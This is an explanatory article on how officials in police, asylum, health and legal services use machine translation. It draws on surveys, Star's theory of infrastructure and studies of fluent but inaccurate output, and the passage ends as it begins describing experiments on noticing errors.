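# Unnoticed Errors in Machine Translation Used by Asylum, Police and Legal Authorities

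## Machine translation and its use by public officials

Machine translation is the translation of text or speech by software. Google Translate is the best-known example, but others include DeepL, the translate buttons in web browsers and meeting software, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT when used to translate. The first free online system appeared in 1997. Most people know these tools from everyday uses such as reading a product review or a social media post. Police officers, immigration officers, social workers and solicitors also use them at work, usually through the same free websites and often with nobody present who knows both languages.

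### How the software produces a translation

Early systems applied rules that linguists and programmers wrote. Statistical systems, which learn from existing translations, became more prominent in the 1990s, and neural networks overtook them in the mid-2010s. Neural networks also learn from translations, but they use more of the surrounding text and make fewer errors.

To train a neural translation system, developers give it a very large number of sentence pairs, each an original with a human translation. The system turns the original into lists of numbers and predicts the translation one piece at a time, a piece being a word or part of a word. Whenever it gives too low a probability to the piece that the human translator actually wrote, the training procedure adjusts the network a little. Later, when an officer types in a question, the finished model makes the same kind of prediction with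 no human answer to compare it with. It assigns a probability to every piece that could come first, picks a likely one, then does the same for the second piece given the first, and carries on until it predicts that the sentence has ended. For an original x and a translation made of the pieces y1 to yn, the probability of the whole translation is

P(y | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | y1, x) × … × P(yn | y1, …, yn−1, x)

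and the software looks for a translation that makes this product high. Nothing in the calculation compares the result with what the speaker meant. In the book *Translate*, Vieira (2026), a translation scholar at the University of Bristol, gives an example from late 2024. British officials say that a patient has been "sectioned" when the law forces that patient to stay in hospital. DeepL and Microsoft's translator both rendered the word in Portuguese as cut or divided into sections, presumably because that sense is far more common in ordinary text.

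Machine translation depends on examples, so it is usually worse for low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on.

Chatbots translate using large language models, which developers train to predict the next word in huge quantities of general text. Balashov (2025), in *Translation in the Wild*, notes that these models translate very well between many pairs of languages even though, unlike dedicated systems, they have no translation-related training objective. The paper asks where the ability comes from. The practical difference for an official is that a chatbot takes instructions, so the official can describe the situation or ask for simpler wording, and the translation changes accordingly.

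*Automatic interpretation or automatic translation of speech* describes speech translation tools as combining three functions in a single program: speech recognition turns the voice into text, machine translation turns that text into the other language, and speech synthesis reads the result aloud. If speech recognition transcribes a word incorrectly, the program translates the wrong word. Manufacturers have put such tools into phones and earbuds, and more recently into police body cameras.

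Professionals separate translation, which deals with written text, from interpreting, which deals with speech. Apps can combine the two, since an officer can type a question, play the translation aloud and read the answer off the screen. For judging risk, it is more useful to distinguish between checked and unchecked output. Raw machine translation is output that people use without a check by someone who knows both languages. The alternative is to have a linguist, or at least a competent speaker, read the output against the original and correct it. One health worker in Vieira's research said their organisation machine-translated letters to save money and then had speakers of the language proofread them. Only a minority of respondents mentioned any such check.

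### Who uses it

The largest survey of the practice comes from Britain. Vieira (2024) recruited respondents for *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* through Prolific, an online panel that pays its members small sums to answer research questionnaires. Between 23 February and 7 April 2024, 2,520 people working in health, social care, legal services, emergency services or the police gave valid answers to a screening questionnaire. Of these, 829 (33%) also gave valid answers to a longer questionnaire about using machine translation at work. This is a cautious figure, since 998 people had reported work use at the screening stage. Vieira also discarded 76 of the longer responses because the person might have meant a human interpreter reached through an app, or had otherwise misunderstood the subject.

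Of the 829 workers, about 40% had used a machine translation tool at least once a month over the previous year, and nearly half had used one only a few times. Most (78.3%) had used one in frontline tasks or for public-facing information, and the most common purpose (56.3%) was speaking with someone in person. Nearly all (96.1%) had used Google Translate, while 10.1% had used a chatbot. More than half had used personal devices. In 68% of cases, the worker had typically decided alone to use machine translation.

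Most respondents were satisfied with machine translation. Some 82% agreed that the tools had let them achieve their objective, 81% that the tools had worked well for their purposes, and only 11% thought that the risks outweighed the benefits. Nearly nine in ten felt at least somewhat confident that they could overcome a language barrier with machine translation, although 72.2% said that their workplace training had never mentioned it. These answers show whether an exchange seemed to work, but few respondents could have judged whether the translation was right. English was the first language of 92.9%, and the foreign language they most often knew was French, while the translation they most often needed was from English into Polish.

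The sample limits what the survey can show about asylum or policing. A paid online panel over-represents people who are comfortable with the internet. Over 80% of those screened worked in health or social care, compared with 247 people in legal services and 103 in the police. The survey left out government administration, so its findings don't cover asylum caseworkers. The published percentages imply that about 57 of the 103 police respondents used machine translation, a higher share than in any other sector, but 103 panel members are too few to represent British police.

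A Finnish survey is more relevant to law enforcement. For *Automatic translation in public services*, İlkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen (2026) adapted the Bristol questionnaire and circulated it between 15 September and 31 October 2025. Excluding 12 translators, there were 449 respondents, and police officers were the largest occupational group, with 88. Of the 449, 82% (368) had used machine translation to deal with a language barrier at work. About half of these users (51%), or roughly two in five respondents, did so at least once a week.

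The Finnish users relied on the tools more for writing than for conversation. 60.2% had used them for email, chat and similar messages, and 41.7% to publish or share information, but only about a quarter had used them face to face. Google Translate was again the most used tool, at 82.3%. Chatbots were used by 52.4%, five times the British figure from eighteen months earlier. The two samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but an increase that large probably reflects a real change in habits.

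Satisfaction was also high in Finland, where 88.0% of users agreed that machine translation had helped them reach their objective and 93.5% would use it again, compared with 82% for each in Britain. A somewhat smaller share than in Britain agreed that it suited their purposes (75.0% against 81%). Nearly all (94.8%) had at least some confidence in overcoming language barriers with it. Respondents were less sure about the risks. A little over half disagreed that the tools involve more risks than benefits, and 34.5% chose the middle of the scale.

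Some of that satisfaction is well founded, because the most common language pairs were Finnish with English and Finnish with Swedish, and most respondents knew all three languages to some degree. They could use the software as a drafting aid and notice its errors. Others were translating into Russian (14.1%), Ukrainian (9.0%) or Arabic (7.1%), which very few respondents spoke. İlkılıç and colleagues doubt that they can separate the two situations in their data, so the survey cannot show how satisfied people were when they had no means of checking the output. They are planning a new survey of that group.

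The other weakness was recruitment by snowball sampling, through a conference leaflet, personal contacts and requests to organisations to pass the invitation on. This brought in many police officers and inspectors but few health workers, and it may have attracted people already interested in the subject. The 82% therefore cannot be used as an estimate for Finnish officials in general.

In *Reaching multilingual communities*, Orrego-Carmona, Ghosh and Valdez (2026) examined what organisations know about their own translation habits, whereas both surveys above asked individuals about theirs. Between March 2024 and April 2025 they sent a questionnaire to charities, community groups and local councils in the West Midlands, an English region where people speak more than 100 languages. They worded it to pick up activities that staff might not recognise as translation. Of 109 responses, 45 were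 complete and valid: 25 from charities, 12 from local government, 5 from community organisations and 3 from others.

Of the 41 who answered the question, 24 said that their organisation used machine translation. Only 5 of 36 said that it had a translation policy, and 2 of 34 had received any training in using the tools. Less expectedly, in some of the four organisations that sent in more than one response, colleagues contradicted each other about whether machine translation was used at all. When Orrego-Carmona and colleagues asked whether particular teams relied heavily on it, 5 of 7 council respondents did not know. An organisation whose staff do not know where machine translation is used can hardly tell outsiders, such as lawyers or auditors, which of its letters or case notes were machine-translated.

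West Midlands respondents were also much less enthusiastic than the British and Finnish users. Only 13 of 36 said they were satisfied. Asked why they used the tools, 19 of 34 said they had no better alternative, while 11 said the tools served their purpose well. Charities and community groups named languages that mainstream tools handle poorly, such as Tigrinya, Somali and Dari, and this may explain some of the difference.

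The survey's numbers are very small, and the organisations that replied may care more about language than those that did not. Of the 45 respondents, 41 were senior or middle managers, so the survey is better evidence of what managers know than of what happens at the front desk. That is a strength for assessing institutional awareness, since managers are the people who ought to know.

### How much depends on the tool

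A count of users does not distinguish a nurse explaining visiting hours from a police officer seeking consent to a search. Vieira classifies such cases along two axes. The first is reliance, or how far the people involved depend on the software to understand each other, as opposed to an interpreter, a shared language or gestures. The second is the stakes of the communication.

Where both are low, the tool is a convenience. A trainee clinical psychologist used machine translation on session materials to get a sense of the wording before meeting a patient with a human interpreter. If the software got a phrase wrong, the interpreter could correct it.

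Officials can rely heavily on machine translation in exchanges where an error would do little harm. A public health worker working with Polish- and Urdu-speaking families relied on it entirely to tell pregnant women when their taxi was coming and where their next appointment was. A wrong time would have been a nuisance, but people would soon have discovered it.

Vieira worries most about heavy reliance on machine translation when the stakes are high. In one example, a traffic officer has a professionally translated consent form in the vehicle but asks for consent through machine translation instead, so the driver's legal position depends on a sentence the officer cannot read.

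The remaining combination, high stakes with low reliance, may be less safe than it looks. Some social workers who did not trust their interpreter used an app as a second opinion. Vieira calls this a precarious strategy because the software is unlikely to be more reliable than a qualified professional. If the two disagree, the social worker cannot know which is right.

A single conversation can also move between these positions. One police officer in the survey used a tool to get a name, an address and a rough account of what had happened before calling an interpreter. An address is easy to confirm, but investigators and courts may later compare the first account with a second one, and a difference introduced by the software can look like a change of story.

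### Why officials turn to it

Official advice often discourages the use of machine translation. Guidance from England's National Health Service advises against it in primary care, and some local NHS trusts have said, in reply to freedom of information requests, that they do not use it. Even so, 15% of the users in Vieira's survey said that using it was the procedure their employer recommended, though some may have meant only that everyone around them used it.

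Officials often use machine translation because they cannot wait for an interpreter. A social worker whom Vieira calls Rudo went with the police to the home of a parent who had hit and bruised a child. The officers were about to make an arrest, and Rudo had to find out whether a friend or relative could take the child, who would otherwise go into temporary foster care. The parent spoke no English, and the telephone service needed thirty or forty minutes to find an interpreter. In the meantime, Rudo used Google Translate to explain what was happening, which Rudo and the police could not otherwise have done, and thought this helped calm the situation.

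One counsellor reported that interpreters had missed appointments several times without notice, and that typing into Google Translate was then the only way to explain the situation to clients who spoke no English. Others complained of bad phone signals and of services that they had to book long in advance. After a baby died in London in 2017, a review found that services had once booked a Mandarin interpreter for the mother, who spoke Vietnamese. The review also recorded that a support worker's attempts to text her through Google Translate had failed.

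Cost explains much of this scarcity. Institutions save money by buying interpreting from agencies, which hire freelancers. Two American job advertisements from late 2024, which Vieira compares, illustrate the effect on rarer languages. A California hospital offered a staff Spanish interpreter at least $81,806 a year for day shifts. A language company offered a contractor rates starting at 40 cents a minute, or $24 for a full hour, to interpret Haitian Creole and French at night. Few institutions need Haitian Creole often enough to employ an interpreter, and such pay is unlikely to keep many qualified people available at night.

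Members of the public may also prefer machine translation. In the British survey, 15% of the workers who used it said that the other person typically started using a tool and they went along with it. A midwife said that women often turned down professional interpreters for privacy and convenience. A patient at a sexual health clinic, whose English was good but not quite good enough for the subject, refused a telephone interpreter and asked for Google Translate. People understandably want to keep a stranger out of an intimate conversation, but the privacy is only partial because their words go to a technology company.

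Machine translation does help people, and officials who use it are less careless than its errors alone would make them look. A dementia support worker knew that the hospital discouraged Google Translate, but used it to tell very distressed patients where they were and that staff were trying to help. The alternative was to restrain and sedate them. Machine translation can also give refugees some independence. Orrego-Carmona and colleagues cite Swiss research by Delorme Benites and others, in which it gave women who would otherwise depend on a companion a chance to speak for themselves. Orrego-Carmona and colleagues also describe MATIAS, a Belgian project that translates staff messages into 17 languages and sends them to residents of asylum reception centres over WhatsApp. Staff and residents commented positively on a pilot in seven centres. The designers intended the platform for simple practical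 messages, and one risk they raise is that institutions will come to rely on it for more.

When Vieira presented the survey findings at a meeting in the British Parliament in June 2025, someone asked whether it would be safer for communities to learn English. Vieira agrees that it would, but says that learning a language takes years and a person fleeing danger needs to be understood on the first day.

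None of these reasons explains why respondents to the British survey had also used machine translation for letters to patients, information leaflets and consent forms, which nobody needed immediately. A trainee clinical psychologist who knew English and some French used it for letters and often needed Polish and Vietnamese. An organisation can pay once for a professional translation of a consent form and use it for years, and Vieira finds very few good reasons for using machine translation on fixed, reusable text with legal weight. Written use is also harder to detect than use in a face-to-face conversation, where both people can see the phone. A letter or case note does not show where its wording came from unless somebody adds that information, and the use is covert when nobody tells the reader or the person concerned.

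## What makes a technology infrastructure, and why it is overlooked

Some people who use machine translation at work forget that they have done so. In the British survey, Vieira asked respondents who had reported no such use whether they would consider it, and some replied that they already had used it. One remembered talking through Google Translate with an Italian woman with dementia, who no longer understood English as well as before. Another had used it at work, though "not on written text", and had assumed that speech did not count. They were probably not hiding anything, since they volunteered the information. Vieira concludes that the translations were not particularly memorable to people focused on the service they had to provide. The replies don't show how often this happens, but any survey or official record that depends on staff reporting their own use may miss some of it.

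Sociologists of technology have studied this kind of inattention in their work on infrastructure. The word usually means roads, pipes and power lines, but the American sociologist Susan Leigh Star used it for any system that other work depends on and that its regular users take for granted, which can include forms, codes and software.

### Star's account of infrastructure

The account grew out of a software project that failed. *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) describes the Worm Community System, a digital library for about 1,400 biologists in some 120 laboratories who studied the same tiny worm. In the early 1990s, Star and Ruhleder interviewed and observed more than 100 of these biologists at 25 laboratories. Most said they liked the system, but most never signed on, and many turned to simpler internet tools that were then spreading.

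Star (2002), in *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice*, later recalled that some biologists had claimed to use the system when they did not. Some showed it to the evaluators and then went back to their familiar tools. Vieira's respondents made the opposite mistake and did not mention a tool they used. The biologists were taking part in a special project and had evaluators to please, whereas nobody had ever presented Google Translate to Vieira's respondents as something special.

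Star and Ruhleder concluded that people should ask when something is an infrastructure, not what it is. Their example is a city's water supply. A cook relies on it to make dinner without thinking about it, a city planner treats it as one variable in a complicated calculation, and a plumber sees it as something to fix. The role of the pipes depends on the work each person is doing. Star adds that "one person's infrastructure is another's brick wall". For example, the graphics that make the web easy for most people to use were an obstacle that a blind person had to find a way around.

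Geoffrey Bowker called the deliberate study of such background systems "infrastructural inversion". *The Infrastructural Turn in Media and Internet Research* (Hesmondhalgh, 2022) explains that he took the idea from the psychology of perception, where a viewer can switch between seeing a shape and seeing the ground behind it. The researcher likewise makes the background the subject. Star and Ruhleder cite a historian, Yates, who showed that the ordinary file folder was central to changes in how American companies managed their work.

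Star studied the International Classification of Diseases, the list of codes that doctors and statisticians around the world use to record illnesses and causes of death. It runs to more than 2,000 pages, and she found it duller than a telephone book. Its choice of codes affects which illnesses and deaths governments can count. It had codes for falling from a car or a commode but not from an elephant, and for absinthe addiction but not for sniffing petrol, a serious problem among young Aboriginal people in Australian cities. Anyone could have found these gaps in the published volumes, but few people had a reason to look. In her 1999 essay *The Ethnography of Infrastructure*, Star called for more study of such "boring things".

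A questionnaire can have a similar effect on a small scale. When Vieira asked users of machine translation what training would have helped them, an emergency doctor first answered that nothing specific was needed, but in the same reply started to wonder whether an inaccurate translation could invalidate a patient's consent. The doctor had used the tool at work without having had a reason to consider this.

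### Testing machine translation against the list

Star and Ruhleder list eight properties of infrastructure. O'Connor and Tanasescu (2025) write in *Translation and infrastructure* that translation scholars have rarely used such ideas. They argue that all translation depends on infrastructures at every point and is also an infrastructure itself, which can help or constrain communication. Machine translation in public offices fits some of the eight properties better than others.

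First, infrastructure sits inside other structures and technologies. Machine translation does, because companies have built it into browsers, phones and websites. Larsonneur's *Visibility as value* describes translation as increasingly a free feature of platforms run by a handful of very large technology companies. Many people therefore use it without choosing a translation product.

This can have consequences that users have no reason to expect. In 2016 a German journalist and a data scientist posed as a company and obtained a set of German browsing records for free. Vieira recounts that the web version of Google Translate puts the text a user enters into the page's address, and a browser add-on had been collecting the addresses of the pages people visited. The records therefore included text that a police officer, presumably without thinking about the browser, had translated for a fraud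 investigation, along with the officer's full name, telephone number and police division.

The second property is transparency in use, meaning that people don't have to set the system up afresh for each task. Machine translation has this property. Several of the workers who told Vieira that they needed no training said this was because the tools were easy to use, and one healthcare assistant called them "pretty self-explanatory". They were right about operating the app, but they mentioned no other kind of skill. Star, who came to computing from sociology, joked that when computer scientists call something transparent they mean opaque. A user of machine translation sees the question and the answer but doesn't have to look at the step in between.

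Infrastructure also reaches beyond a single event or place. In April 2021 alone, Google Translate processed over twenty billion requests to translate webpages. *Everyday machine translation* (Vieira and Al Sharou, 2025) reviews how people use machine translation in web browsing, on social media and in person. But the technology's reach varies by language. A French speaker in a British police station can probably rely on it for simple matters, while it may hardly be infrastructure for a Tigrinya speaker, because the main tools handle Tigrinya poorly.

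The fourth property concerns how people learn to use the system. Star and Ruhleder observed that members of a group take its tools for granted, while newcomers have to learn about them. One care worker told Vieira that colleagues had used machine translation, so there was no reason not to do the same. But officials generally learn to use it at home or on holiday, as nearly everyone with a phone does, rather than by joining a profession. They bring the habit to work, and can be thoroughly used to the tool before their employer gives any guidance on when to use it.

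Infrastructure shapes the conventions of a group's work and is shaped by them. Star and Ruhleder's example is the QWERTY keyboard, which computers inherited from typewriters. Some conventions are forming around machine translation. A care worker described learning with a colleague to speak clearly and in short sentences, because otherwise the translation was nonsense. Formal conventions are less developed. When Vieira asked about training, a senior healthcare manager, who would normally be expected to know the rules, asked whether staff had to declare that they had used machine translation.

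The sixth property is standards, by which Star and Ruhleder mean the common formats that let one system plug into another. Machine translation relies heavily on these. Most people would think first of the standards a product must meet before it goes on sale. Vieira points out that keyboards, light bulbs and window glass all have to meet such standards, whereas there is no accepted standard of accuracy that a translation system must meet before its release. A cook can safely ignore the pipes because engineers test the water, but when an officer uses Google Translate on a personal phone, nobody in the police station has the job of testing the translations.

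The seventh property is that new infrastructure grows on an installed base, as when companies laid optical fibres along old railway lines. A good example is CBP Translate, an app that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers use to communicate with travellers. The Department of Homeland Security states on its website that CBP developed the app. Vieira accepts that this is technically correct, because CBP developed the app and its screens, or paid someone to do so. But the translations come from Google, and a traveller could easily suppose that they come from the US government.

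Checking a translation with a second tool is less reliable if both tools run the same software. If a lawyer doubts a sentence from CBP Translate, enters the original into Google Translate and gets the same answer, the lawyer may only have run the same software twice. Border agents could also mistake a match for confirmation, since FedScoop, an American news site about government technology, reports that they use Google Translate too. Even products from different companies can share an error if their developers trained them on similar material.

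Star's later version of the list adds that people repair and change infrastructure piece by piece, never from a central point. Machine translation fits this description poorly, because a company can replace the model on its own servers, and every office that uses the service then gets different translations without doing anything. Staff who have had good results for a year may no longer be using the system they started with.

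### When a failure still reads well

The remaining property is that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks down. Star and Ruhleder's examples are a server that goes down, a bridge that washes away and a power cut, all of which people can notice without knowing how the technology works.

Machine translation can fail like this too, when the phone has no signal or the screen fills with gibberish. In its worst failures, a sentence can read perfectly naturally (high fluency) while badly distorting or omitting the meaning of the original (low adequacy). An official who reads only the translation carries on, because the app is working, the answer is clear and there is no sign of an error.

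In the summer of 2023, the Chinese version of the New York City Department of City Planning's website said that "the Chinese Communist Party and the public" could make wise decisions on projects. The English text used CPC to mean City Planning Commission, but Google's software translated it as the Communist Party of China. A department representative said that nobody they worked with had encountered such an issue before. Vieira comments that people who cannot identify errors may treat the absence of bad news as good news. The department had used the tool long enough for staff to feel comfortable with it, but that experience gave them almost no information about whether the Chinese was right.

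The page was broken for readers of Chinese from the day it went up, but the department thought it was working until somebody pointed out the error. So breakdown also depends on the observer, just as infrastructure does in the example of the cook and the plumber. This is hard to see in Star and Ruhleder's own examples, because everyone in the building notices a power cut.

A hospital study from Los Angeles suggests such failures can be common. In 2019 researchers at Olive View-UCLA Medical Center found obvious translation errors in 75% of the discharge instructions that staff had written in Spanish without a set text, and most of the errors came from machine translation. One patient's note read, in Spanish, "your United States is normal", because the software had translated "US", short for ultrasound, as the country. The errors were obvious to people who knew Spanish, but the notes still reached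 patients. The study covered only one hospital, and translation software has improved a great deal since 2019. Better software would reduce errors, but it would not help staff recognise the ones that remain.

People do not always stop using a tool when they notice it failing. A Pennsylvania state trooper kept using Google Translate after it had turned a driver's long answers into short pieces of nonsense. Vieira thinks convenience and inertia help explain this. The trooper was already using the app, and switching to another method would have taken effort. A total failure would have forced a change, but users have a reason to keep trying a tool that works for most sentences.

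### Opacity, secrecy and normalization of deviance

Several things besides the inattention that Star described keep machine translation from scrutiny. People often confuse them with that inattention, but the remedies differ.

Technical opacity is a different problem from being overlooked. A neural network produces its translation through so many calculations that an official cannot follow them to find out why it produced one word rather than another, however much thought the official gives to the tool. A technology can also be open to inspection and still be overlooked. Anyone could read the codes in the International Classification of Diseases, but hardly anyone examined them. Similarly, if a company published every detail of its model, a caseworker would be no more likely to remember having used it. A note on the file that reads "translated with Google Translate" would not explain the model,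 but the next reader would know from it that there was something to check.

Larsonneur calls the companies' business practices opaque. They collect data from users' interactions in ways that are hard to see, and they depend on workers, mostly low-paid and recruited online, whose labour is hidden. Larsonneur argues that the industry's value increasingly comes from this data and less from the translated text. Because this kind of opacity benefits someone, it is closer to secrecy.

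Secrecy requires a person who knows something and chooses to withhold it. A healthcare support worker told Vieira about using machine translation without senior management's approval, while knowing that the official procedure was to bring in a human translator. If the worker also hid this from the managers, it was a secret. The respondents who forgot that they had used machine translation were not keeping it secret. CBP Translate falls somewhere in between, because the agency's wording omits Google's role but an outside researcher still established it.

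The use of machine translation is covert whether staff decide not to mention it or never think to, and a person who receives a translated letter cannot tell which happened. If a rule requires staff to disclose machine translation, punishment may deter someone who is hiding it. It will have little effect on a conscientious nurse who does not think of a quick look at a phone as "using AI", or as anything that needs recording.

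In her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the American sociologist Diane Vaughan described another way that risky practices escape attention. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but those flights returned safely, and engineers and managers gradually began to accept it as a tolerable risk. Then the seals failed on a cold morning and seven people died. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. A group departs from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard.

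Some of the British evidence fits this description closely. When Vieira asked what procedure employers recommended, a healthcare facilities manager named the telephone interpreting service, but added that most of the staff used Google Translate because the service charged the healthcare provider. They knew the official method and had replaced it with one that was cheaper and had apparently caused no trouble. The health service itself sends a confusing signal by discouraging machine translation in its guidance while using it on many of its own websites.

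Vaughan's idea applies only where there is a standard to depart from, and a 2023 investigation found that most NHS policies did not mention machine translation. Star's account fits these workplaces better because it explains how a tool can become routine without anyone having permitted or forbidden it. Neither account establishes that individuals check translations less carefully as they get used to them. Psychologists would call this automation complacency, and it needs separate evidence.

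### Is it really invisible?

The best-known criticism of Star's account comes from the anthropologist Brian Larkin. In *The Politics and Poetics of Infrastructure*, Larkin (2013) complains that almost every study of infrastructure, including an earlier book of his own, repeats the claim that it is invisible until it breaks. He calls the claim "a partial truth" and, as a description of infrastructure in general, "flatly untenable".

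Larkin's counterexamples are persuasive. Electricity was so central to the image of the modern state in Mongolia that people called it "Lenin's light". Residents of a Mumbai slum knew their two water pipes by the political parties that had supplied them. When Indonesia launched its first satellite, President Suharto pressed a button set among the jewels of a ceremonial dagger. In each case the people in power wanted everyone to notice the infrastructure. Larkin argues that infrastructure can be anything from invisible to a grand spectacle, and that researchers should ask how and why people make it visible or invisible.

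Star had partly anticipated this. In her 2002 essay, she calls the idea of an invisible background good enough for most purposes but "both too shallow and too absolute" for serious analysis, and the plumber in the 1996 paper does see the pipes. But that paper also refers to the "normally invisible quality" of working infrastructure, and later writers repeated this part.

Larkin is right about machine translation. A phone that an officer holds out to a driver at the roadside is visible to both of them. Technology companies also pay to advertise their translation tools. Samsung's advertising for a feature that translates phone calls suggested using it to call a taxi abroad, but its terms, as Vieira notes, give no assurance that the output is accurate. Apple's terms warn users not to rely on its translation app where they could come to harm. The companies advertise the convenience and disclose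 the risk in terms that few people open. *The machine translator's visibility* finds machine translation hugely useful, but identifies problems in how people describe and market it and in how developers use training data.

CBP Translate is also easier to understand by asking about its purpose than by simply calling it invisible. The agency publicises the app, but the supplier is less visible. This alone does not show that the agency meant to mislead anyone.

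Visibility also varies between the people in a conversation. In the book, Vieira distinguishes primary users, who operate a tool, from secondary users, who have to deal with its output because somebody else chose to use it. A man whom police question through a phone app is a secondary user. The app may be a routine convenience for the officers, but he has to work out what they want from its output and may have no other way to answer them. Vieira's article *The many guises of machine translation* examines such meetings with figures of authority alongside translated websites. It draws on postphenomenology, a branch of philosophy that studies how technologies mediate between people and the world. The article argues that people can be immersed in machine translation without having decided to operate it, and that it can persuade or misinform them as well as help.

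Larkin's objection rules out the general claim that machine translation is invisible, but not the narrower claim that particular people stop paying attention to it while doing particular jobs. The forgotten uses are direct evidence for the narrower claim. Machine translation can also become invisible after the conversation ends. Everyone in the room may have seen the phone, but a lawyer who reads the file a year later will find only a statement in English.

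Hesmondhalgh more fundamentally questions whether the theory explains anything. Drawing on work by Frederiksen and Schmidt, Hesmondhalgh argues that Star and Ruhleder's central idea is incoherent. If something is infrastructure only while a person uses it as such, then by the same reasoning a chair is a chair only while someone is sitting on it. The cook, the planner and the plumber presumably all know that one system supplies the water. Hesmondhalgh also finds the list of properties so vague that "organization" or "culture" could replace "infrastructure" in several of them. In the everyday sense of the word, machine translation would count as a service that runs on an infrastructure of cables and data centres.

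Whether sociologists call the software infrastructure matters little to officials, since a mistranslated statement does the same damage either way. The complaint about explanation is more serious. Hesmondhalgh observes that this tradition has shown little interest in causes, and the test above has the same weakness. Email and spreadsheets would also pass most of it. Machine translation can match the list closely even if errors get through for another reason. An officer who cannot read Somali cannot check a translation against the original, however much they worry about Google Translate.

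## Why people relying on a translation cannot see its errors

An officer who knows only English can judge an English translation's fluency (whether it reads naturally) but not its adequacy (how much of the original meaning it conveys), because that requires understanding the original. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces this distinction to a 1993 paper by White and others on evaluating translation software.

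Two sentences from an experiment by Xiao and colleagues show that some translation errors are harder to notice than others. In the first, a woman says in Spanish that she looked at a string instrument in a display case. The English version reads "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase", and most readers would notice that "bristle" is wrong. In the second, she says that she stepped on letters and signs from many languages. The English version reads "Write letters and signs of many languages", which gives readers little reason to suspect that the original verb was "stepped on". Both translations also lost the "I", which Spanish marks in the verb ending, and so turned her account of what she did into an instruction.

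Neural systems are prone to fluent mistranslations because they predict each piece of a translation partly from the words they have already produced. This keeps the sentence grammatical even when its meaning is wrong. If a system wrongly begins a sentence with "Write", for example, "letters" is a very likely next word, so the rest of the sentence fits the mistake. Older statistical systems joined short phrases together and often left the grammar broken, which gave readers a sign that the translation might be wrong.

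Chatbots may make translation errors even harder to notice. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which fluent wording and smooth dialogue gave people false confidence in a translation. It adds that chatbots tend to sound confident even when they are wrong.

### Types of critical error

Critical errors are those that could change a decision or harm someone. Many involve a single short word or part of one.

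Mistranslated pronouns are a common example of errors that readers cannot see. In one Afghan asylum claim, "I" became "we". Persian and Turkish use the same word for "he" and "she", so software translating into English has to pick one. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) gives the example of an architect who thinks "her" day is going well and, in the next sentence, is happy to discuss "his" career. A reader would reasonably conclude that there were two architects.

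CIOL, the British Chartered Institute of Linguists, has published a speaker's warning that names, numbers and negatives are also weak points of machine translation in health and public services. Software can blend parts of the names of people, places or drugs. Countries write numbers and dates differently, so a translation can mislead even when the software copies every digit correctly. In German, 1.500 means fifteen hundred, but an English reader takes it as one and a half. The date 3/4 is in April to a British reader and in March to an American one.

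A translation can reverse a speaker's meaning and still read normally, so a reader would have to know the speaker's views already to suspect a mistake. Many languages use double negatives, and a system that mishandles one can turn "do" into "do not". Dropping a prefix can also reverse the meaning. In an experiment by Mohammed and colleagues, translation models turned "disarmament" into "armament" 46 times.

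Omissions are even harder to notice because they leave nothing odd on the page. If a witness says "he hit me, but only after I pushed him" and the translation leaves out the second half, the reader still sees a complete sentence.

Machine translation tools also mistranslate legal and medical terms, since many are ordinary words with a special meaning. Vieira cites a 2024 study of English-to-Lithuanian translation in which the tools got 8% of the medical terms wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for a restaurant menu, but it is too high for a consent form that contains a dozen such terms.

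A reader can catch some critical errors from context. A caseworker with a passport on the desk may notice a wrong birth year, and a doctor would know that "your United States is normal" can't be right. But readers can do this only when they know something about the facts from another source, and officials usually ask questions because they don't know the answers.

### The "sectioned" test

In late 2024, Vieira gave four systems a passage about the Mental Health Act to translate into Portuguese, to test how they handled the British term "sectioned", which means detained in hospital under the Act. DeepL and Microsoft's translator used a verb meaning to cut or divide. Google Translate turned "to section you" into *secá-lo*, "to dry you". GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, wrote in Brazilian Portuguese that the person would be "involuntarily admitted to hospital".

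GPT-4's version was clearly the best of the four, but Brazilian law separates two kinds of forced admission. An "involuntary" admission is requested by someone else, such as a relative, while a "compulsory" one is ordered by a judge. A Brazilian patient in a British hospital who read "involuntary" could easily conclude that a family member had asked for the detention. Patients would probably be puzzled to read that they were being dried, and might ask what the hospital meant. They would be much less likely to question GPT-4's sentence, so its error was the hardest to notice.

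Vieira also asked GPT-4 to translate the term into Swahili, which more than ten thousand people in the UK speak. It offered phrases meaning "special supervision" and "special care". A professional Swahili translator called this "not correct" and said that no single Swahili word conveys the meaning, so the patient would need a full explanation. A translation system given one word will usually return a word or phrase, even when a competent linguist would give an explanation instead.

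A mistranslation can keep sectioned patients from using their rights to appeal and to receive messages from their solicitor, because they must first understand that they have those rights. In Vieira's earlier research, a mental health advocate described using written information from Google Translate with such patients. An interpreter later told the advocate that it was almost unintelligible. The advocate had no way of knowing this before then, and a distressed patient would find it hard to point out.

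The test covered one term, once, so it doesn't show how often systems get legal terms wrong. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 with several generations of stronger models, and a current chatbot that sees the whole passage would probably do at least as well. The difference between Brazilian and British law is a harder problem, because it remains even if a model's Portuguese improves.

Newer systems can also follow a glossary. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, gave systems a list of required translations with each text and measured how often the required wording appeared. Google's downloadable model Gemma 4 scored 92.1%, DeepL 47.8% and Google Translate 38.1%. A hospital could therefore tell a chatbot how to translate "sectioned" and have a good chance of getting that wording, but someone there would first have to realise that the word was a problem and find a linguist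 to supply the right translation.

### Experiments on noticing errors

In 2018, Martindale and Carpuat ran a pilot study of how people react to flawed machine translations. Clumsy English reduced people's stated trust more than a wrong meaning did. The study did not control for whether the errors affected any decision, but both researchers later joined Xiao and colleagues in a larger experiment that controlled for this.

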